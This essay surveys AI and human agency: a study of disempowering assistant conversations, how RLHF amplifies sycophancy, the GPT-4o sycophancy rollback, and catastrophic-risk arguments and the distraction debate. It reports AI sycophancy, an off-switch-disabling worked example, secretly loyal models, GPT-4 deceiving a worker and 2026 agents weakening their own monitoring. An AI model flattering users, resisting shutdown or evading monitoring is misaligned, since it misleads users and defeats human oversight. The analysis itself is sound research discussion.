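The study mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to that of a doctor, who could mislead her patients because she controls their treatment and much of what they know about it, but who usually helps them. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that users had adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018%, signs that users had acted against their values. They found no confirmed case of value judgment distortion. They think these figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to report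 that its advice went badly.

The rates could also be too high. Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that always answered "mild" would fail it only on severe cases. Because severe cases are so rare, even small errors can inflate their rate. If Claude wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, two thirds of the reported figure.

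Two of the four authors, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, list Anthropic as their affiliation, so the company's own staff helped judge its product. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, list the University of Toronto, and Douglas also lists the ACS Research Group. Douglas and Duvenaud had co-written an earlier paper on gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state.

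Sharma and colleagues analysed over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the rise was gradual. People may have become more willing to confide in the assistant, or they may have had fewer technical failures to complain about as models improved, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those rated.

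In the same data, users gave a higher share of thumbs-ups than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average only where there were signs that users had acted against their values or accepted a judgment that wasn't theirs, probably because many of them had come to regret it.

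### How training on approval rewards flattery

Companies use data similar to these ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The developer then adjusts the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the assistant learns to agree with them.

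Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a small bias can grow. (Sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery.) In a simple case of their model, where agreeing answers all score the same and correcting answers all score the same,

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (*q* ÷ (1 − *q*))^β

Here *q* is how often raters prefer an answer that endorses a false belief to one that corrects it, and β is how hard the training pushes toward high scores. Suppose the assistant agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time (odds of 0.25), and raters prefer agreement 60% of the time. After training, it will agree 27% of the time if β is 1 and 65% of the time if β is 5. If raters preferred correction, the same training would make it agree less.

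In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later. The model had been validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, this weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

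The problem is wider than one faulty update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The Decoder describes someone who hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. Reddit users said visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Yet people rated the flattering answers more highly and were more willing to use that model again, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint.

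Approval can reward overconfidence for a similar reason. Someone who asks when to text a man she likes may prefer "wait three to four hours" to an admission that nobody knows. She rates the answer before she finds out whether it worked. Sharma and colleagues found that such false precision was the second most common source of reality distortion, after flattering validation.

Training on approval is only part of the explanation. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of fairly small models at different stages of training. Even models that had only learned to predict text shifted their answers toward a claim in the question, and shifted further if the claim came from a professor. They seldom dropped an answer just because the user objected, but every version with later training did so more often. Developers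 can also use better signals than raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and found that choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were.

### The argument from willing deference

A defender of AI assistants can argue that users lose no agency by deferring to one if they freely choose to do so and would endorse that choice on reflection, because deferring was their own decision. Similarly, a patient who asks her surgeon which operation to have and follows the advice is still running her own life, because she used her judgment to decide whose advice to follow.

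Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They don't regard deference as a problem in itself, and suggest that the high ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". The argument also counts against assistants that withhold their opinion. In the test of Anthropic's scoring model, a direct answer to someone who wanted a moral verdict counted as disempowering, while a reply that referred her back to her own values did not. A woman who has thought about leaving her husband for a year, and wants a blunt second opinion, could fairly find a reply of the latter kind patronising.

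It is hard to know what a user would endorse. Sharma and colleagues imagine someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. If an assistant convinces her that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there, she may support the development and be glad she asked. Her approval is weak evidence of what she would endorse, because it rests on the same false belief. The high ratings from users who had adopted false beliefs suggest that this happens in practice. Her endorsement should count only if she would still give it knowing the facts. Even so, calling every such error disempowerment may be too strong, since a mistake in a newspaper could mislead her in the same way.

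Now suppose she knows the forest is valuable, but the conversation gradually pressures her into thinking economic needs should come first. Asking what she would endorse on reflection no longer helps much, because she would reflect with her new values. But people often change their minds in conversation for good reasons. A better test is whether she would keep her new view after learning how she came to it, for instance that the assistant brought up jobs in every reply but never mentioned wildlife. Researchers can hardly detect this kind of influence from transcripts, so finding no confirmed cases is only weak evidence that it is rare.

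In the last version of the example, her beliefs and values are her own, but she is short of time and asks the assistant to write her public comment. The comment misstates her position. She chose freely to delegate and might do so again, but she wouldn't endorse the comment submitted under her name.

Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which real users sent partners, relatives or former partners messages that an AI had drafted or coached, and many soon regretted it. The summaries, which paraphrase users to protect their privacy, include phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". People also regret messages they wrote themselves, especially when the reply is angry, but "it wasn't me" is a complaint about the message itself. The argument from willing deference fails for these people by its own standard, because they reflected on what they had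 done and did not endorse it. It may well hold for the many others who sent a drafted message and were content with it.

The choice to defer also has to be free. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis, and some users told the assistant that they couldn't think for themselves. Someone in that state may be less able to judge whether to trust the assistant. A user's choice can also change during a conversation. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) describes test conversations in which the assistant was supportive at first but began deciding for the user as she pressed for a more definite answer.

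Willing deference is easiest to defend when the answer doesn't depend on who is asking, as with the tax on the house. She can compare the assistant's record with her own and stop deferring if it gets worse. But whether she should forgive her brother depends partly on what she cares about, and she can't learn that from the assistant's past accuracy. The assistant could still help by asking questions or pointing out something she had missed, but if she simply adopts its verdict, she may never find out what she thinks.

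Even when each person is wise to defer to an AI assistant, the combined effect can harm the public. If 10,000 residents of a town ask the same assistant whether to clear a local forest, and its answers lean slightly toward development, their comments to the town council will reflect that leaning as well as their own views. Each resident might be satisfied with her comment, but the council would have a less accurate picture of what residents want.

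## How catastrophic-risk arguments treat power and human agency

People who warn of AI catastrophe, like critics of present-day harms, talk about power and agency. They describe ways in which people could permanently lose means of correction such as elections, which let residents replace a town council that misjudges what they want. They disagree about whether the power would end up with an AI system, a small group of people, or nobody in particular.

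### An AI system that escapes human control

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, reconstructs the best-known argument, mainly from the work of Nick Bostrom:

1. Developers build an AI system far more capable than people.
2. Its goals differ from what they intended. Intelligence is no guarantee of good goals, because a very capable system could have almost any aim.
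3. Whatever its goals, it can usually achieve more if it keeps running and controls more resources. It therefore tries to stop people from switching it off, and acquires computers, money and energy.
4. Each gain makes the system more capable, so the next gain is easier.
5. By the time people try to stop it, they can't.

In Bostrom's example, a system's only goal is to make paperclips. It kills everyone because people might switch it off and their bodies contain material it could use.

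An example shows when the third step holds. Suppose an agent that keeps running finishes its task 90% of the time, and there is a 20% chance that someone switches it off first. Its chance of finishing is 72% (0.8 × 0.9). If it could disable the switch without delaying the task, its chance would rise to 90%, so an agent whose only goal was to finish would disable it. But if disabling the switch took so long that its chance of finishing fell to 70%, it would leave the switch alone. A designer could also give the agent a goal that includes obeying an order to stop.

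Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that staying switched on and gaining resources can help an AI system reach its goal, but only for some goals in some circumstances. They add that a trained system may not act on such an incentive even when it exists, and may fail if it tries.

If the argument is right, the AI system ends up with the power, and people lose their agency because it outmanoeuvres them. The company that built the system also loses control, so it matters little how powerful the company was.

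### A small group that uses AI to seize a state

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described a catastrophe in which AI systems obey people who use them to seize power. Anyone who stages a coup needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and those people can refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, the plotters would need far fewer allies. A head of state might openly make military AI loyal to him alone. Someone inside an AI company might secretly train its models to be loyal to him, even in systems sold to an army. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons.

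This argument is the closest to the critics' claim about concentrated power, because people hold the power and AI is their tool. The danger depends less on market share than on how many people can secretly give orders to a company's or government's AI, and whether anyone else would notice. Three people with that ability at a small company could be more dangerous than a monopolist whose staff can inspect every change to its models.

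The weakest step in the argument is the claim that AI could replace people. Someone still has to repair the drones and run the power stations, and those workers could strike. The plotters would need AI that is good at physical work as well as planning, or a big enough lead to frighten everyone else into helping. They would also have to trust the AI. If it replaced their soldiers, nobody would be left to restrain it, and if it had goals of its own, it could remove the plotters too.

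### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies through many ordinary decisions to use AI because it is cheaper or works better, even if no one plots to take control and no AI rebels. Gradual disempowerment concerns whether people in general can still influence what happens, whereas situational disempowerment concerns one person's beliefs, values and actions.

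The key premise is that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because they need people. People also steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think the need for people matters more and is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Emerson equated one party's power with the other's dependence on it, so citizens have power over a state to the extent that it can't do without their work, taxes and cooperation. AI gives the state another way to get these things.

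A woman who buys a coffee relies on farmers, drivers and baristas who work for wages, and she pays with wages from her own job. If AI takes over most work, that money would go to whoever owns the AI, and businesses would have less reason to make what former workers want. Firms would face strong pressure to replace workers, because a trained model can be copied in minutes while a human expert takes years to train. Software is also exempt from the payroll taxes and safety rules that apply to human employees. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make AI more necessary.

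Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces $100 and workers get $50. If the economy grows to $1,000 while workers' share falls to 10%, they get $100. They are twice as rich but relatively disempowered, because they now receive a tenth of all income instead of half and businesses pay less attention to what they want. If their share falls to 1% instead, they get $10 and are absolutely disempowered, and they may be unable to afford land and energy that AI businesses also want. In the researchers' simplified model, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before AI can do every task, so several years of rising wages wouldn't refute the argument.

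Governments expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-powered state to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments need less from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. Even a dictatorship now relies on police who might refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could replace those police, and AI surveillance could find the organisers before a crowd formed.

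An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits the damage it can do. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of a culture's content, an idea could spread without benefiting anyone. As an early example, Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted the conversations and journalists wrote about them. Later models learned from that text, and some, including models from other companies, could fall into the character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and Sydney became famous because people found it entertaining, so the case is weak evidence that ideas can already spread without human interest.

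### How a loss in one domain speeds the others

States, markets and public opinion often restrain one another, but the same connections can also spread a problem. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to influence both politicians and the public. A country where AI does most of the work might go through these stages:

1. Companies replace their staff, and unions lose influence because a strike no longer stops production.
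2. The companies spend some of their larger profits on lobbying against AI rules and on persuading the public that the change is good.
3. To prevent poverty, the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. Citizens now depend on the government for their living, and it depends on the companies for revenue.
4. The government cancels an election or ignores a protest. Citizens have no work to withdraw and little tax to withhold, and the government can threaten to stop their payments.
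5. Anyone who proposes using less AI has to explain how the country would keep up with richer and better-armed neighbours that use more.

The third stage is the most troubling, because government payments, a sensible remedy for poverty, weaken people's influence over the state. Kulveit and colleagues see the same problem if a government polices AI-made culture to protect its citizens, since the government would gain power over what people read and believe. None of these stages is inevitable, and at the third the government could give people shares in the companies instead of payments.

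### Votes, ownership and resistance

Citizens who still had the vote could use it to stop this. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections might continue but decide less, because politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and voters might no longer understand the results. Their comparison with oil states has an exception in Norway, which was already a democracy when it struck oil in the late 1960s and has remained one. A state with another source of money therefore doesn't have to neglect its citizens. But Norway still taxes wages and staffs its army and ministries with Norwegians, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state needed neither its citizens' taxes nor their work.

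People could also keep some influence through what they own. Kulveit and colleagues agree that owners of capital might live well, but they cite Millidge's reply that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. If a family's wealth grows 3% a year while the country's total wealth grows 10%, after 30 years the family is 2.4 times as rich, but its share of the total has fallen by 86%.

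This supports relative disempowerment better than absolute, because the family is still rich. Someone who owned part of every company, including the AI companies, would keep her share as long as the state protected her property. But most people own far too little for that to help them much, and Kulveit and colleagues fear, among other things, that the state might stop respecting people's rights.

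In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects more broadly that in both Kulveit and colleagues' account and Kasirzadeh's, every feedback loop makes matters worse and societies slide toward catastrophe with hardly any opposition. People often resist new technologies and change how others use them. They may also act on what they expect, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run on it. The coalition of unions, churches and political opponents behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* fits his account, since much of what its members oppose hasn't happened yet.

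Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and stop the process, but they argue that pressure in one domain undermines resistance in the others, and that firms and countries that hold back lose to those that don't. Jedlička is right that they assert this more than they show it. But his objection is strongest for the early stages, when employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers. Resistance would be harder later, so it matters a lot whether people act while they can still withhold labor or taxes. Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would make the outcome safe, and he thinks it could lead to serious social conflict.

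### Early signs in American pay and jobs

If workers are losing their place in the economy, their share of income should fall. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total that people and companies earn from production. 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). A separate measure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics stood at 52.8% in the second quarter, also a record low (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share at around 60% for over a century, but they used a different data series, so the gap between their figure and these two doesn't measure a decline.

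Workers' share of US income began to fall long before people were using AI chatbots. It stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and started to drop in 2001, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a November speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Sunil (2026), in *US workers’ share of GDP falls to record low*, names automation, globalisation and weaker unions as causes. AI may have added to the automation, but its effect can't be measured from the overall share alone.

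Workers' pay can also rise while their share of income falls. If workers and owners each receive $50 one year, and workers receive $52 and owners $54 the next, the workers' share drops from 50% to 49.1%. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (July 2026), Barr treated AI's effect on inequality as an open question and said that lower- and middle-income workers might benefit most.

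The jobs figures are more recent and fit the timing of AI better. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report that found the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicts. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Irwin and Brown say only that AI's effects "may be" showing up as slower hiring.

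That caution is justified, because the 1.5 million figure depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued. April 2023 was also only five months after ChatGPT's launch, when few firms could have replaced many staff with it. Companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and then borrowing became more expensive. Better evidence would compare otherwise similar occupations that differ in how much of their work AI can do, as the studies of freelancers did.

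Even if AI had caused both shortfalls, they would support only the first part of the argument, that employers need people less. They wouldn't show that governments have become less responsive. Kulveit and colleagues also want researchers to track things such as the share of major business decisions that AI makes and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow.

### Harms that accumulate until a shock

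Kasirzadeh's own argument starts from harms that critics already describe, including manipulation, surveillance, insecurity, lost jobs and violations of rights. Each weakens the institutions that hold a society together, and each makes the others worse. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

In her example, set in 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake media have left people unsure what to believe. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets, distrust hampers attempts to restore order, and riots spread. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. People lose their agency in this story because the institutions they act through have broken down, and this can happen without anyone ending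 up with the power.

In a 2023 CNN interview, Geoffrey Hinton said his concerns were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks separating the two sets of concerns is a mistake, because harms like those Gebru describes could help cause an existential catastrophe.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains why damage would spread, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, and most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. Another objection is that so many interacting harms are impossible to track. Kasirzadeh answers that the world is that complex, and that better monitoring could show when a system is close to failing.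 That would help, but until someone specifies the danger points in advance, almost any bad news will seem to fit the theory.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts accumulating harms and gradual disempowerment in one category, "gradual loss of control", because both are unintended and involve many systems. People would experience the two very differently. Electricity fails in Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating harms, while the society in Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment may be growing richer as its people lose control of it.

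### The eight claims compared

The table sets the four arguments about catastrophe beside the four claims about present-day harm.

| Claim | Who holds the power | How people lose agency | Time scale | Can people reverse it? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI escapes control | The AI system | It evades or overpowers them | Possibly sudden, once AI is capable enough | No, if it succeeds | Theory and tests of AI systems |
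| A group seizes a state | Those who command the AI | Nobody can refuse the group's orders | Sudden, after preparation | Very hard | Past coups and forecasts of AI's abilities |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions that AI largely runs | Institutions stop needing them | Years or decades | Harder the longer it continues | Economic history and trends |
| Accumulating harms | Possibly nobody | Institutions break down | Years of decline, then a sudden collapse | No, once society collapses | Scenarios and comparisons with other complex systems |
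| Concentrated power | A few companies | They depend on terms they can't control | Now | Yes, through rivals, courts and new laws | Market shares and contracts |
| Loss of choice | Employers, agencies and software makers | They can't refuse AI or contest its decisions | Now | Often, but slowly | Court cases and public inquiries |
| Creators' loss of control | AI developers | Companies use their work without asking | Now | Partly, since payment doesn't remove a work from a model | Court rulings and freelance earnings |
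| Dependence and lost skill | Owners of the AI | They can't check it or manage without it | Months or years | Probably, with practice | Experiments, mostly short |

Claims about present-day harms have better evidence than catastrophic-risk arguments, and people have more ways to reverse the harms. Of the catastrophic-risk arguments, gradual disempowerment is the most similar to the present-day claims, because both describe people losing bargaining power when dependence changes. People who lose a skill become more dependent on an AI company, whereas under gradual disempowerment the state becomes less dependent on its citizens.

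### Whether concentration today leads to catastrophe

Some critics think that today's concentration of power is an early stage of a catastrophe, but Sienicki and Sienicki argue that "concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment". Someone who predicts either outcome must also explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it would fail.

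There is evidence of harmful uses of power, such as Microsoft's threat to restrict search data and the European finding that Google favoured its own services. There is much less evidence that checks on this power fail. Customers can change suppliers, regulators can issue orders, employees can refuse to cooperate or tell the press, and voters can elect a government that breaks a company up. Suppose each of these four checks had a 30% chance of failing. If they failed independently, the chance of all four failing would be about 0.8% (0.3⁴). If one cause could disable all four together, the chance could be as high as 30%. Completing the catastrophic-risk argument therefore mostly requires finding such a cause and showing that it is at work.

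Gradual disempowerment suggests one possible kind of evidence that catastrophe is approaching. All four remedies depend on powerful organisations needing people as customers, staff, taxpayers or voters. To show that this need is disappearing, researchers would have to find cases in which a remedy failed for that reason. A company might defy a court because the government could no longer run its own services without that company's AI. A regulator might be able to check a company's claims only with the company's own models. Concentration can be harmful without such cases, but a few of them would be better evidence than any market share.

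The failure would also have to be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki count people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost all meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic way of regaining it, so a long delay in correction isn't enough. In 2018 an observer of Robodebt could have concluded that correction had failed, but the government stopped averaging incomes the next year.

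Catastrophe doesn't always require concentrated power. Gradual disempowerment is driven largely by competition. Firms and countries use more AI because their rivals do, and fifty AI companies might speed this up more than five would. Concentrated power matters most for the argument about coups, because plotters at a dominant company or in a government have fewer people to win over. Dictatorships often end when the ruler dies or his guards change sides, and AI guards might outlast him and never defect. But to make his regime permanent, they would have to stay loyal to him and his successors for generations, and people who expect AI to escape human control doubt that anyone could ensure that.

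## Whether attention to catastrophe crowds out present harms

Many critics object to talk of AI catastrophe, without trying to refute it, on the grounds that it draws attention or resources away from harms AI is already causing. This claim is called the distraction hypothesis. The critics mostly mean warnings about a superintelligent system that escapes control. Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating harms is unlikely to distract people from surveillance or lost jobs, because it is made up of such harms.

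In June 2023 Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, complained that a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem regulators needed to solve. That month the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender accused corporate laboratories of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Their argument has four premises:

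1. Attention and money are limited.
2. Talk of catastrophe takes them from present harms.
3. Present harms are certain, while catastrophe is speculative.
4. AI companies gain from the shift.

### Limited attention

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, make the fullest case that attention to catastrophe competes with attention to present harms. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what deserves notice. They point out that a large asteroid could also wipe us out, but governments spend little on preventing that because climate change seems more pressing. They would still fund some research on extinction by AI, but they don't want that risk ranked with pandemics and nuclear war.

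Attention is limited, but present harms and catastrophe may not compete mainly with each other. Suppose a newspaper publishes 20 articles a month on AI, 15 about present harms and 5 about catastrophe. After an open letter makes the news, it publishes 60, half on each. Present harms have fallen from 75% to 50% of its AI coverage, yet readers see twice as many articles about them, and the extra articles displace stories about sport or housing. A critic who cites the lower share and a defender who cites the higher number would both be right. But a parliamentary committee with time for only one AI bill does have to choose between present harms and catastrophe.

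### What headlines do to people's concerns

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis on the public. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines each group read would differ in subject but not in tone.

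Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks a change unlikely to be due to chance.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
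| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more concerned about existential risk without consistently making them less concerned about immediate harms. In the first study, the headlines even made AI seem more capable of causing such harms.

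The one contrary result is the drop of 0.42 points in how much people thought immediate harms would matter. Critics would predict this, since a biased hiring tool may look trivial next to extinction. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and if all of them were false, three or four would still pass the usual 5% test by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the 0.05 threshold, with an adjusted P value of 0.051. That is too close to justify ignoring the drop. A better reason to doubt it is that the third and largest study didn't replicate it, and found a small change in the opposite direction. The two studies measured views of immediate harms differently, though, with each person rating one randomly chosen statement in the second study and all of the statements in the third.

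These experiments also measured survey answers rather than budgets or laws. A participant can give both kinds of harm a high rating, but a foundation that spends a dollar on one can't spend it on the other. Hanna and Bender complained about the attention of regulators, whom these experiments didn't test. Reading five headlines once may also have less effect than years of coverage.

### Laws, money and research

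Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for evidence that concern about existential risk had distracted policymakers from present harms, and judged the claim largely unsupported. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, though he signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk in 2025, which weakens the veto as evidence. Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit did emphasise existential risk, which Swoboda and colleagues think natural for an international meeting. They also concede that there may be some trade-offs; for instance, removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, lists among his affiliations the Future of Life Institute,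 which published the 2023 pause letter.

Part of their case comes from a study posted on an online forum in late 2023. After that spring's extinction headlines, Google searches for prominent critics of present harms stayed roughly level or rose. The Ford and MacArthur foundations kept funding the critics' organisations. Searches for "copyright" seemed to fall when interest in extinction rose, but most of those searches probably had nothing to do with AI. All of this evidence was collected within months of the headlines, and foundations can take longer than that to change their priorities.

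More recent funding figures don't suggest that attention to catastrophe has crowded out present harms. In October 2025 ten American foundations, again including Ford and MacArthur, pledged $500 million over five years to give people a stake in AI's future, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025). Their interests include labour, democracy, education and the arts.

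Efforts to prevent catastrophe are also well funded. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) complain of "outsized resources". They report that one funder, Open Philanthropy, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. But the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that AI's growing prominence hasn't yet brought in much money from newly converted donors.

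Work on catastrophic risks and work on present harms appear to rely on largely different donors, so more funding for one need not mean less for the other. The figures can't show what the ten foundations would have pledged if nobody had mentioned extinction, but their pledge comes to only $100 million a year, about 0.03% of what four technology companies expected to spend on data centres in 2025.

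Research shows a similar pattern. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to identify 6,442 papers on AI safety (mostly about keeping systems reliable and under control) or AI ethics (mostly about fairness and accountability). Of these, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, and 609 were mixed. Safety research hasn't overwhelmed ethics research, at least in total. And because the two fields together make up only 6% of the papers, either could grow a great deal by displacing work on other subjects.

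Researchers in the two fields mostly work separately, with about 83% of collaborations staying within one field. This separation probably limits direct competition for researchers, but it also means that few people are well placed to notice when one field's methods would help the other.

### Whether AI companies gain

The *Nature* editorial, as quoted in the philosopher Huw Price's *Big bang, low bar* (2024), argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

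Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, contrasts AI executives with the tobacco executives who met in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI executives, he argues, point to future dangers instead, which makes present ones look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. His main evidence is the conduct of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated the warning that AI could lead to human extinction and, seconds later, praised American companies' voluntary rules. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to water down much of the AI Act. That sequence is suggestive, but worries about European competitiveness could also explain her push to weaken the Act.

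Warnings may also work as advertising. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it described how the model had tricked a worker into solving a test designed to keep bots out. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI left out the prompts and other help people had given the model, which made GPT-4 look more cunning than it was.

If fear is a sales strategy, it has drawbacks. Warning of a vastly more powerful AI prompts the question "Then why are you racing to build it?", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Optimism may not help much either. Anthropic's chief executive, in remarks that Willison (2026) reproduced, said that most people find talk of AI curing cancer deceptive, and that companies would regain trust only by curing it.

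In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier AI. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute regards such announcements as only "a way to manufacture public trust". It may be right, but a critic could make the same charge if Anthropic announced that its models were perfectly safe, so the announcement alone doesn't settle the question. How companies act when they aren't addressing the public is better evidence, and it is mixed. They have pursued antitrust exemptions while asking for safety rules, which fits the critics' account. But according to Swoboda and colleagues, whistleblowers alleged in 2024 that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company that wanted to frighten regulators would have had no reason to do that.

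A warning can also be true even if a company profits from it. Brauner and Chan, who helped collect signatures for the 2023 extinction statement, write in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that most of the signatories were academics who didn't work in the industry.

### Certain harms and speculative ones

Some present harms, such as Robodebt's, can be known without a forecast, but the size and causes of present harms can still be quite uncertain. Studies disagree about whether experienced doctors lose skill when they use AI, and no one knows how many of America's missing white-collar jobs are due to AI.

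Catastrophic harm from AI is still a prediction. In May 2026 Bender told the BBC that AI companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). However, during 2026 AI agents broke into outside computer systems and weakened their own monitoring. These incidents are evidence for some concerns about loss of control, although none came close to a catastrophe.

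Price thinks uncertainty is a poor reason to set a danger aside. His slogan "big bang, low bar" means that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. In January 1986 engineers warned that cold weather could make seals fail on the space shuttle *Challenger*. They couldn't prove it, managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its own engineers put the risk at about one in 100. A critic who wants to dismiss the risk of extinction therefore has to be extremely confident that it won't happen, and Price doubts that the editors of *Nature* had the expertise to justify that confidence.

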